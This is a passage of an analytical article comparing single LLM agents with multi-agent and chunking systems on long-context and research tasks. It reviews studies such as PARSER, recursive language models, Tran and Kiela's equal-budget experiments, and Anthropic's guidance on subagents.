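For example, let T be the length in thousands of tokens, and suppose that the single model loses 0.0001T² and the divided system 0.005T.

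| Length in tokens | Single model's score | Divided system's score |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 50,000 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 100,000 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 200,000 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

With these invented numbers, splitting wins beyond 50,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens it wins easily, but a score of 0.37 may still be too low to be useful. The proposition also doesn't specify the length at which splitting starts to win, and for a strong model that could be far longer than any text a user has. However, a single model will also fall behind even if its loss grows only linearly with length, provided it loses more per token than the divided system.

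### Six tasks with 128,000 tokens

Xu and colleagues tested five models of the GPT-4o generation on six tasks. The models had to look up a value by its key, find the kth-smallest or kth-largest number, summarise a book, answer two sets of questions about texts, and identify a character whose name the researchers had masked in a script. The texts were 128,000 tokens long, and the chunks ranged from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. In each system that split the text, the manager and the workers used the same model.

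| Task | GPT-4o mini, whole text | GPT-4o mini, best chunk length | Llama 3.1 70B, whole text | Llama 3.1 70B, best chunk length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value lookup | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| kth number | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Free-form questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Book summaries | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Masked character | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

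Splitting helped both models on the first five tasks. On the number task, it also let them outscore a stronger model, GPT-4o, which scored only 0.33 when it read the whole list. That result shows how easily these models made mistakes on a long input. A few lines of code would sort the list without error, though, so the result isn't evidence that a team of agents is a good way to handle numbers.

The table makes splitting look somewhat better than it is, because it shows the best of seven chunk lengths, chosen after the scores were known. On free-form questions, Llama beat its whole-text score of 0.56 only with chunks of 16,000 tokens. With chunks of 64,000, it scored 0.41. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 0.15 with chunks of 1,000 tokens, which is worse than reading the whole text or guessing among four options.

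On the masked-character task, Llama's score rose from 0.04 with the shortest chunks to 0.17 with the longest, as one would expect if the clues lie far apart. *Plan, divide, and conquer* (2026), a plain summary of the research from Together AI, where several of the researchers work, concludes that for such tasks a strong model reading everything is "still the only way to go". The evidence for this is thin, because the two models in the table also failed more than 80% of the time with the whole script, and the workers had only one chance to reply.

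A system can also search the text first and give a single model only the matching passages. With a keyword search, Llama's lookup score rose from 0.15 to 0.81, still short of the 1.00 it reached with chunks. Its score on free-form questions fell from 0.56 to 0.14. A key is easy to search for, but the passages that answer an open question may share few words with the question.

### How long should a chunk be?

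Short chunks are less likely to confuse the workers than a long input, but they break more connections between parts of the text and give the manager more replies to combine. Except on the masked-character task, GPT-4o mini and Llama did best with chunks of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The best length varied with the task and the model, so designers have to test for it.

A small test is often enough to choose a chunk length. Xu and colleagues tried the method described earlier, which runs every candidate length on a few documents, with three models on free-form questions and book summaries. It matched the best possible score in one of the six cases with three documents per length, in four with five documents, and in five with ten. Together AI says that five documents are sufficient. That is a little optimistic, because with five documents Llama scored 0.24 on summaries, against 0.28 with the best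 chunk length.

Overlapping the chunks to preserve connections between them helped little. When each of Llama's 16,000-token chunks shared 1,000 tokens with the next, its score rose from 0.24 to 0.25 on summaries, fell from 0.63 to 0.54 on free-form questions, and stayed at 0.07 on the masked-character task. An overlap of 1,000 tokens can keep a sentence intact at a chunk boundary, but it is too short to connect distant passages, such as those in chapters 2 and 30.

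### Does a single model's loss grow fast enough?

The published scores allow a rough test of the proposition's main assumption. If the loss grows faster than linearly with the length of the text, it must more than double when the text doubles from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Model and task | Loss at 64,000 tokens | Loss at 128,000 tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, kth number | 0.616 | 1.109 | 1.8-fold |
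| GPT-4o mini, kth number | 0.994 | 2.207 | 2.2-fold |
| Llama 3.1 70B, kth number | 0.942 | 2.408 | 2.6-fold |
| GPT-4o mini, value lookup | 0.151 | 0.511 | 3.4-fold |
| Llama 3.1 70B, value lookup | 0.094 | 1.897 | 20-fold |

Only GPT-4o falls short. But some of its loss doesn't come from length, since it was right only 67% of the time on lists of 1,000 tokens, a loss of 0.400. Without that part, its loss more than triples, from 0.216 to 0.708, so the extra loss from length did grow faster than linearly over this range.

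The loss can't keep growing forever. On a question with four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, so even a model that has lost track completely has a loss of only about 1.39. The proposition requires a loss with no upper limit, but guessing limits the loss on a task like this. The opposite problem arises when a model gets everything wrong. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model tested, scored 0.00 on the longest lists, which makes its loss infinite, but the framework assumes that every score is above zero. The proposition is therefore best read as a claim about texts that are long enough to confuse a single model but not so long that every system is guessing.

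Xu and colleagues also sort the tasks by which loss is largest, and they put value lookup among those where all the losses are negligible, because chunk length barely affected the score. But their comparison stopped at chunks of 64,000 tokens, so it left out the largest change: Llama's score rose from 0.15 to 1.00 when it read the text in chunks instead of whole. Lookup is therefore the study's best argument for splitting with Llama, though splitting could not help GPT-4o, which made no lookup errors at any length. The size of each loss depends on the model as well as the task, which is important now that models have improved.

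### How much do the models of 2026 lose?

The best current models can find things in very long texts. In one test, a model has to reproduce the right one of eight similar passages hidden in a text. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to a million, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, writes that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting difficulties with long texts.

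Tasks with several steps still get harder as the text gets longer. In GraphWalks, a model has to follow links through a network described in the text. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on texts of 256,000 tokens and 79.4 on texts of a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Both losses grew about 2.5-fold while the text became four times as long, so loss evidently does not always grow faster than length. GPT-5.6 Sol's loss on the hidden passages, by contrast, grew 3.4-fold when the length doubled.

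The most informative recent comparison is in *PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Its questions require linked facts, such as which of two films had the director who died first, and those facts are scattered among up to 6,400 paragraphs. PARSER's lead agent never sees the text. It sends a question to a set of readers, each of which has one chunk of about 4,000 tokens, and readers that find nothing relevant abstain. The lead agent uses the findings to write its next question, for up to 12 rounds. The table compares PARSER with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has a million-token window and read the whole text at its highest reasoning setting.

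| Length in tokens | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whole text | PARSER |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 90.6% | 87.8% |
| 28,000 | 92.2% | 88.8% |
| 112,000 | 92.2% | 87.2% |
| 224,000 | 87.5% | 89.6% |
| 448,000 | 82.8% | 88.5% |
| 896,000 | 80.5% | 88.0% |

PARSER used small models by current standards, a lead agent with 9 billion parameters and readers with 4 billion each. The crossing that the proposition predicts does appear here, between 112,000 and 224,000 tokens, but its exact position is uncertain because each question counts for almost a percentage point. On another question set, HotpotQA, PARSER led at every length, but the researchers had trained its lead agent on questions from that set.

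Another test isolated the effect of chunk length. A 4-billion-parameter lead agent put its questions either to many readers with short chunks or to one reader with the whole text. With many readers, it scored 85.7% at 56,000 tokens, 85.4% at 112,000 and 85.4% at 896,000. With one reader, it scored 83.9%, 74.5% and 53.1% at the same lengths. Because the lead agent was the same, the difference must come from how much each reader had to read. For the two longest texts, the researchers had to extend the single reader's context window beyond its normal limit of 262,000 tokens, which may have made the last drop worse. A stronger reader would also lose less. With reasoning switched on and no lead agent, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 80.5% at 7,000 tokens to 60.9% at 224,000, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost less than one point on the same questions.

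PARSER's results also show a limit of the three-loss framework, in which each worker replies once. When the lead agent asks in rounds, as in the grandchild example, a link between distant chunks need not cause a loss. PARSER's scores stayed nearly level when the researchers reversed the order of the facts, whereas two systems that carry a running summary through the text did much worse.

The drawback is that the readers reread the text in every round, although the system can reuse some of the computation. With one question at a time, PARSER took 78 seconds on texts of 896,000 tokens, while a single model answering without extended reasoning took 185. On texts of 7,000 tokens, PARSER took 5.3 seconds and the single model took 1.2. PARSER also used two graphics processors, while the single model used one.

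There is little reason to split short documents. In *ChunkRank* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions about documents that fit easily in its context window. On two sets of simple factual questions, splitting scored 36% and 59%, while reading the whole document scored 35% and 57%. With only 100 questions in each set, these differences are too small to be meaningful. On questions that required linking facts, splitting scored 34.6% and reading the whole document scored 55.1%. That test was deliberately harsh, because it cut documents of about 1,300 tokens into 256-token pieces and the system took the first answer that any piece produced.

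### A model that splits the text with code

In all these systems, the designer decides in advance how to cut the text. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) leaves that decision to the model. The system stores the text as a variable in a Python session and initially gives the model little more than the text's length and a short sample. The model can write code that searches the text, cuts it up, and calls a language model on any piece. After each step, the system shows it only the beginning of what the code printed. Everything else stays in variables, where it takes up no room in the context window.

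To find the most common complaint in 10,000 emails, the model could write a loop that sends them to a smaller model in batches of 50, asks for a label for each email, and counts the labels. The model that writes the loop acts as the planner, each call as a worker, and ordinary code as the manager. An orchestrator that must write out every brief has room for only a limited number of workers, but a three-line loop can make thousands of calls.

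Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5 mini for the calls. They call the design a recursive language model because a call can also start another system of the same kind, with its own Python session and calls. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Method | Questions about code, 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens | Research questions, 6 to 11 million tokens | Labelling and counting, 131,000 tokens | Comparing pairs, 32,000 tokens |
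|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the text directly | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent that repeatedly summarises | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, no calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, three levels of calls | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

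GPT-5's window holds 272,000 tokens, so the texts for the research questions and some of the code questions didn't fit. The other two columns are a fairer test of whether splitting beats reading, because GPT-5 could read those texts whole. The labelling task, from the OOLONG benchmark, involves classifying nearly every entry in a long list and combining the results. The pairs task involves considering nearly every pair of entries, and a list of 1,000 entries contains 499,500 pairs. GPT-5 couldn't do that much work in a single answer. When the researchers varied the length of the text, the recursive model was consistently ahead only beyond about 16,000 tokens.

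Part of the saving comes from leaving text unread. Answering a research question cost $0.99 on average with one level of calls, while having GPT-5 mini read all the documents would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. The main model often used code to search for likely names and phrases, and sent only the promising passages to GPT-5 mini. On the labelling task, the recursive model couldn't skip anything and cost three times as much as reading the text directly ($0.43 compared with $0.14).

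The model still has to divide the task well. The researchers also tried GPT-5.2 on hard reasoning problems made up of linked subproblems. The recursive version raised the overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered the mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the prompt included hints on how to divide the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. Without a warning in its prompt, Qwen3-Coder, an open model, made thousands of calls for basic tasks.

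### Is it the calls or the code?

The recursive model's gains may come more from being able to search the text than from recursion. When Zhang and colleagues put the text in a file instead of in the prompt, an ordinary coding agent's score on the questions about code rose from 18 to 64, slightly above the score of the recursive model with one level of calls.

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, tested this directly at Apple by rerunning the system with and without calls.

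| Task | GPT-5 with calls | GPT-5 without calls | Qwen3-Coder with calls | Qwen3-Coder without calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 59.5 | 65.2 | 59.8 | 53.8 |
| Research questions | 86.0 | 89.7 | 37.1 | 36.3 |
| Labelling and counting | 53.0 | 50.5 | 45.7 | 39.1 |

They conclude that recursion is not the main source of the gains. The evidence for this is fairly good on the tasks they tested. Qwen3-Coder scored 20.0 on the questions about code when it read the input directly, so access through code accounts for most of its improvement. But they did not test the pairs task, where GPT-5 scored 43.9 without calls to a model and 76.0 with three levels of calls. Such calls should help most when a task requires judging what thousands of sentences mean, because code alone can find a name or count labels but can't make those judgments.

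Alizadeh and colleagues also propose a rival method that makes eight attempts and picks one based on agreement among the attempts, the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. Even without calls, it scored 74.1 on the questions about code with GPT-5. The eight attempts ran in parallel, so they took about as long as one but used far more computation. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method makes better use of a fixed amount of computation.

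The Apple researchers' results for shorter texts are a more serious objection. Below 131,000 tokens, the recursive model often did worse than the same model reading the text directly. It was also less useful for questions about documents and past conversations than for code and tables. The poor results below 131,000 tokens seem to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the recursive model had an advantage beyond 16,000. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. The Apple researchers included many questions that depend on understanding a whole document, while Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of length with a search for one hidden phrase and the two list tasks.

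Wang (2026) found similar harm in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, a small replication with two open models. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek v3.2 found a hidden phrase every time when they read the text directly. With one level of calls, their success rates fell to 90% for Kimi K2 and 85% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 with one level and 344.5 with two. In one two-level run, DeepSeek was asked to find the "magic numbers" hidden in a text but instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics from its training.

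On labelling tasks of up to about 65,000 tokens, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 when it read the text directly and 60.0 with one level of calls. DeepSeek's score rose from 0 to 42.1, but it scored zero only because it wrote long explanations of the answers it had found instead of using the short form the grader expected. Some of Kimi's losses had a similar cause, since it often returned a line of Python instead of an answer. The replication ran 20 questions once in each condition, so it is best taken as a warning that splitting can be unreliable and slow. Some of the delay is avoidable, because the published software makes its calls one after another.

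Other ways of managing a long context can outperform the recursive model. *Context Language Models* (2026) compared several methods using Qwen3.6 27B with a context of 32,000 tokens. On research questions like those above, a form of repeated summarising was the strongest existing method and beat the recursive model. In the original tests with GPT-5, summarising had lost to the recursive model by about 20 points. The two studies used different models and settings, but together they suggest that the recursive model's advantage depends heavily on how well the underlying model writes and corrects its own code.

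*LCM* (2026) describes a design in which the model needs less of that skill. The model specifies a file, a prompt and an output format, and a fixed program runs the prompt on every item, up to 16 at a time in the published example. The model can't make mistakes in writing the loop because it doesn't write one, much as programmers using MapReduce didn't have to manage their machines. The model still has to choose a prompt and a format that return the information needed for the final answer.

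## Do the gains survive when a single agent gets the same budget?

The best-known result in favour of dividing work among agents comes from Anthropic's Research tool. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research questions. Willison had doubted that such systems were worth the trouble, but wrote that Anthropic's post had changed his mind.

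In one example, the task was to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The orchestrator divided the companies among its workers, and the team found the answers. The single agent ran its searches one after another and failed to find them.

The 90.2% is presumably a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 10 points to 19 or from 50 to 95. The team also did far more computation, which is a bigger difficulty. In Anthropic's data, an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. The team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, although the averages may come from different kinds of tasks.

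Suppose the single agent scores 40 with 100,000 tokens and the team scores 76 with 375,000. Finding the cause of the gain would also require the single agent's score with 375,000 tokens. Extra computation would account for 30 of the 36 points gained if that score were 70, but only 5 if it were 45, and the division of the work would account for the rest. The 90.2% figure compares the team only with a single agent on the smaller budget.

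Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, the set of hard web searches. *Parallel Subagents Unlock Research Scale*, a summary of the post, reports that the figure was 95% with the number of tool calls and the choice of model included. The correlation between tokens and scores fits two explanations. Any system might do well if it uses enough tokens, or dividing the work might help by letting a system use more tokens productively, since each worker has its own context window and a single agent eventually fills its only one.

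### Why a message can't add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a single agent should usually do at least as well when the budgets are equal. They start from a theorem in information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that the agents in a divided system pass on. If the agents compute M from C, then

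I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Here I(Y; C) is the mutual information between the answer Y and the context C, which measures how much C reduces the uncertainty about Y. Processing the context can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

For example, suppose a contract is equally likely to contain a penalty clause or not. Anyone who reads it without error learns the answer, which is one bit of information. A worker reads the contract and reports yes or no, and is right 90% of the time whether or not the clause is there. Its report contains about 0.53 bits of information about the answer, and a manager that sees only the report will be wrong at least 10% of the time.

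Tran and Kiela also prove the result for error rates. An agent with the full context could write the same messages itself and then apply whatever rule the manager uses to turn them into an answer. The lowest possible error rate is therefore never higher with the full context than with only the messages.

Dividing a task sometimes loses nothing. For example, to find the second-smallest number in a list, the two smallest numbers from each chunk are as good as the whole list. The theorem implies only that agents dividing a task can't beat a single agent that has all the same information and uses it perfectly.

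### Five designs with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction with four models: Qwen3 30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used questions from the FRAMES and MuSiQue datasets, which can only be answered by linking several facts. The prompts contained no documents, so the models had to supply the facts from memory.

Each system had a budget of 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason, not counting the prompt or the final answer. The single agent could use the whole budget in one call, while the other designs split it among their workers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both question sets.

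| System | How it works | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One call with the whole budget | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Sequential | Workers carry out a planner's steps in order | 36.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Subtask-parallel | Workers handle separate subtasks at once | 32.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Parallel roles | Two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all get the full question | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
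| Debate | Two agents answer, then criticise each other's answers | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | Several agents answer and a judge picks one | 28.0 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

Only the sequential and subtask-parallel designs have a planner that divides the question, and they did worst at 10,000 tokens. In the other three, several agents work on the whole question, and these designs almost caught up with the single agent. So the experiment is stronger evidence against dividing this kind of question than against using several agents.

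The designs that caught up with the single agent also used more of their budgets. The budget was only an upper limit, and the single agent often stopped well before reaching it. With Qwen3 and a limit of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the single agent used 1,462 tokens on average and answered 27.1% of questions correctly, while the ensemble used 6,230 tokens and answered 24.5% correctly.

Tran and Kiela looked more closely at the sequential design because it resembles a single agent's reasoning, except that each step ends in a message. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 33.1% of 1,175 MuSiQue questions correctly, and the sequential system answered 28.7% correctly. The single agent alone was right on 124 questions, and the sequential system alone on 72. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 experiments.

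In 23 of those 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the sequential system's reasoning but not in its final answer. Giving the correct answer in all 23 would have raised its score to 30.6%, so these lost answers account for a little under half of the gap. In most of the other cases, the system never wrote down the correct answer. It tended to consider more people, places and things than the single agent did, and to drift from the question's conditions.

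The single agent kept its lead over the sequential system when the researchers reworded the MuSiQue questions, but the lead mostly disappeared when they removed the limit on thinking. They ran five versions of Gemini without a limit, up to a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The single agent led by 3.9 points with one version and by 0.2 or 0.3 points with the other four.

### Where the single agent lost

With only 100 thinking tokens, most of the multi-agent designs beat the single agent. Tran and Kiela give this result little weight because no system can reason usefully in so few tokens.

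The largest exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES. With a budget of 100 tokens, the single agent scored 36.8% and the sequential system 65.4%. At 500 tokens, the scores were 60.0% and 66.0%. The single agent caught up at 1,000 tokens, but at 10,000 the ensemble scored 71.9% and the single agent 69.2%, a difference that Tran and Kiela treat as a tie.

Debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro was another exception on MuSiQue, beating the ordinary single agent at every budget. At 10,000 tokens, debate scored 45.8%, the ordinary single agent 42.8%, and a single agent prompted to think longer 43.6%. Tran and Kiela's conclusion that single agents consistently match or outperform the alternatives is therefore slightly too strong, although debate doesn't divide the question into parts.

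These exceptions all involve Gemini, and Gemini's budgets are hard to compare. Google describes the thinking budget as a guide, so the model can exceed it. With a budget of 100 tokens on FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported thinking-token count was 84 as a single agent and 281 in the sequential system. Much of the large performance gap at that budget may come from the extra tokens.

With a budget of 500 tokens, the reported count of thinking tokens was higher for the single agent (494) than for the sequential system (354), but the single agent's visible reasoning was shorter, at about 373 tokens compared with 620. In another case, the reported count for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1,687, but only about 359 tokens of reasoning were visible. Nobody outside Google can tell from these numbers which system did more computation.

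The two open models give a cleaner test because the researchers could enforce the token limit exactly. On MuSiQue, the single agent beat all five multi-agent designs with both models at every budget of 500 tokens or more. On FRAMES, the best multi-agent designs roughly tied with the single agent at 10,000 tokens.

### Damaged reasoning

A single agent might lose its advantage if it can't use its context well. Tran and Kiela tested this with Qwen3 on MuSiQue. They let the model produce up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning, used a program to damage that text, and had the model answer from the damaged version.

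| Damage to the reasoning | Single agent | Sequential system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |
| 70% deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% replaced with random tokens | 20.0% | 22.5% |

As the researchers had predicted, the sequential system scored higher under the two harshest kinds of damage, but only by one to three points. Its score barely changed. One likely reason is that its workers also wrote the result of each step as ordinary text, which the program left intact.

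The single agent scored the same 20.0% with a budget of 100 tokens, so replacing most of its reasoning did about as much harm as preventing it from reasoning. Replacing an agent's reasoning is quite different from giving it a long or confusing document, so the test adds little to the evidence from PARSER, where a single model's score fell as the text grew and the divided system's did not.

### What the theorem leaves out

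The theorem can't explain the single agent's lead in this experiment. The context was only the question, and the manager in all five designs received it along with the workers' replies. No manager was missing information, so the theorem allows a tie. The lead must come from how well the models used their computation, perhaps because one long line of reasoning was more useful than several short ones.

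Mutual information does not measure the effort that reasoning requires. The number 8,051 already determines its two prime factors, so a message containing "83 and 97" adds no information in this sense, but it saves the manager from having to search for them. A worker's message can therefore be very useful to a manager with limited computation even if it contains nothing new.

The theorem also assumes that the messages come from what the single agent already has. A worker that opens a web page can report something that wasn't in the original context. In the S&P 500 example, no agent starts with the names of the board members, so the better system is the one that can find more of them with the same resources. A single agent with every relevant page in its context would again have at least as much information as the team, but it would first have to find and read those pages.

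Tran and Kiela exclude tools from their study, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's. Their results are fairly good evidence that a planner shouldn't divide a short question that one model can answer from memory, but they don't show how much of Anthropic's 90.2% gain on web research came from the extra tokens.

### Equal tokens, equal money or equal time

A researcher who wants to give both systems the same budget has to decide what to hold equal. Suppose a large model costs $10 per million tokens, a small one costs $1, and each agent processes 10,000 tokens a minute. The orchestrator uses the large model for 100,000 tokens, and five workers running in parallel use the small model for 200,000 tokens each.

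The team uses 1.1 million tokens. It costs $2, half for the orchestrator and half for the workers. It takes 30 minutes, 10 for the orchestrator and 20 for the workers. The budget for the single agent, which uses the large model, varies greatly depending on whether it is matched to the team's tokens, cost or time.

| What is equal | The team's total | Tokens the single agent may use |
|---|---|---|
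| Tokens | 1.1 million | 1,100,000 |
| Money | $2 | 200,000 |
| Time | 30 minutes | 300,000 |

A single agent could easily beat a multi-agent system with 1.1 million tokens and lose to it with 200,000, and both results would be correct. Someone who pays for the system probably cares most about money, while someone waiting for an answer may care more about time. An equal token budget is most useful for testing whether dividing the work among agents helps, provided both systems use the same model.

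Counting tokens is also a poor way to estimate cost when a system reads the same text repeatedly. Providers can store text that a model has already processed in a prompt cache and charge less when the model reads it again. *Anthropic开源电商Agent首曝实测数据*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that 90% to 99% of input can come from the cache in Anthropic's design for shopping assistants. A single agent that rereads a long conversation at every step may therefore cost much less than its token count suggests.

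Claims about speed also need a single-agent baseline. Anthropic cut its Research tool's time on complex questions by up to 90% by running three to five subagents at once and letting each use several tools in parallel. The comparison was with an earlier version of the tool that did these things one at a time, not with a single agent. In later guidance, Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems often take longer than single agents, despite running in parallel, because they do much more computation. It says the main benefit of parallel work is thoroughness rather than speed.

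The two systems also have to do the same task. In August 2026, Anthropic compared two ways of finding security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, both using the model Mythos Preview. In one, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. In the other, 45 agents chose where to search, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings.

The independent agents found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. The coordinated agents found 266 with 27 million, or about ten per million. But roughly half of those 266 were outside the main directories where the independent agents had to search. Within those directories, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have come from the coordinated agents' freedom to search elsewhere. The coordinated team, though larger, found only 12 of the 21 flaws that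 the independent agents found.

### Folding subagents back into one agent

Anthropic's advice to developers has become more cautious since the Research result. In guidance written before April 2026, Anthropic estimates that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because several agents may need the same background, they exchange messages to coordinate, and they summarise their results at every handoff. Anthropic had also seen teams spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems and then find that a better prompt for a single agent worked equally well.

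In September 2026, Anthropic published a design for shopping assistants that uses one main agent. 凤凰网's *Anthropic“开源”电商Agent* (2026), from a Chinese news site, contrasts this with the company's earlier promotion of agent teams. Anthropic's reason is that the customer's budget, preferences, shopping cart and orders all belong to one conversation. To handle a return, the agent may need the order history, the current cart and the product catalogue. Separate subagents would each have to fetch that information or keep passing it back and forth. 华尔街见闻 reports that such handoffs can multiply the token cost several times and add seconds to each reply.

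In Anthropic's *Building agents* (22 October 2026), Diane Sarkis recommends that companies consider moving routers, planners and subject-specific subagents into the main agent's loop. A router decides which subagent should handle a request. Many companies had given every team its own subagent, so their systems came to resemble their organisation charts. One company's customer-facing agent had about a dozen specialists, which made replies slower and their tone inconsistent.

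The replacement is a single agent with skills, which are sets of instructions it loads only when needed. At first, the agent sees just a short description of each skill. If a customer asks about a damaged parcel, the agent loads the full instructions for damaged parcels and follows them with the whole conversation still in its context. A subagent would have had the same instructions but only a summary of the conversation.

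The agent can find tools in the same way. The earlier guidance warns that agents struggle to choose among 20 or more tools, which is one reason to divide the tools among specialists. A search tool that loads tool descriptions on demand can cut token use by up to 85% and help the agent choose correctly. The Japanese version of the October article, Anthropic's *エージェントの構築* (2026), adds that models have become much more capable since Claude Opus 4.5, so they need less of the structure that developers built around earlier ones.

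In comparisons at several companies, Anthropic found that a single agent with skills frequently produced better results than a team of subagents, often at lower cost and with less delay. One customer's single agent ran about twice as fast as its multi-agent system. This is useful evidence from real products, but it is hard to weigh. The customers are anonymous, as KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) notes, and we can't tell from "frequently" how often the subagents did better. Some of the gain may also have come from rewriting old prompts during the switch to a single agent.

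Anthropic still recommends subagents in three situations:

- a single agent gets measurably worse as its context fills up
- several tasks can run in parallel, each in a fresh context that the system can discard afterwards
- a single agent has trouble choosing the right tools, or its instructions conflict

These reasons are almost the same as in the earlier guidance, but they apply less often because skills and tool search solve some of the problems that used to require a specialist. Anthropic still uses subagents for the Research tool, which fits the second case.

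## Which tasks gain from being split and which lose?

Anthropic's remaining reasons for using subagents depend on the task, so a design that suits a research tool may be wrong for a shopping assistant. Kim and colleagues measured how much the task matters by running the same designs on six benchmarks. They tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with models of 2025 such as GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs:

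- independent workers, in which three agents have no contact and the system joins their outputs without comparing them
- debate, in which three agents discuss the task over three rounds
- an orchestrator that directs three workers for up to five rounds
- a hybrid, in which the orchestrator's workers can also message one another

The table shows average success rates in percent. It leaves out the hybrid, whose scores were mostly close to the orchestrator's.

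| Task | Single agent | Independent workers | Debate | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 | 60.9 | 63.1 |
| Web search | 31.8 | about 21 | 34.7 | 31.9 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | about 56 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 44.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | 32.2 | 27.8 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 33.2 | 28.2 |

An orchestrator nearly doubled the success rate on financial analysis but halved it on crafting. On the other tasks, it made little difference or lowered the success rate by a few points. The average change of −0.3% across all designs and benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to the effect on any one task.

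Financial questions split naturally into separate tasks. One agent can study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. In Kim and colleagues' example, a single agent searched the web and the filings, then spent five more turns exploring, but its research was still too narrow.

However, the independent workers improved the score by about 20 points, compared with the orchestrator's 28, with no planner and no real manager, so much of the gain may have come from having three agents try the question. The benchmark grades answers against expert checklists, so three answers joined end to end may also have covered more of the required points than one.

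### A three-step task with three agents

Minecraft players make objects by arranging materials on a grid. The single agent made a wall of diorite, a kind of stone, in three turns. It looked up the recipe, moved six pieces of diorite onto the grid, and crafted the wall.

The orchestrator split the same job among three agents. One researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, and a third did the crafting. But looking up the recipe takes one call, and every agent can already see the inventory. Only the crafting needed a separate step, and it had to come last.

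Kim and colleagues attribute the teams' frequent failures to the fixed token budget. Messages about recipes and inventories used up tokens that the agents needed for tracking materials and planning their moves.

The order of the work explains the contrast between crafting and finance better than difficulty does. The financial analyses can run side by side, while each crafting move depends on the one before. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1, and financial analysis (0.407) and crafting (0.419) scored almost the same, even though the score partly reflects how much teams lost on each benchmark, which should have pushed the two apart.

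### What the overhead figures measure

Kim and colleagues report that coordination overhead, the percentage of extra turns compared with a single agent, ranged from 58% to 515%. A turn is one round of reasoning and response. The orchestrator design took 27.7 turns per task and the single agent took 7.2, so its overhead was (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2, or 285%. The last column of the table divides 4,800 tokens, the average budget they report, by the number of turns.

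| Design | Turns per task | Overhead | Tokens available per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
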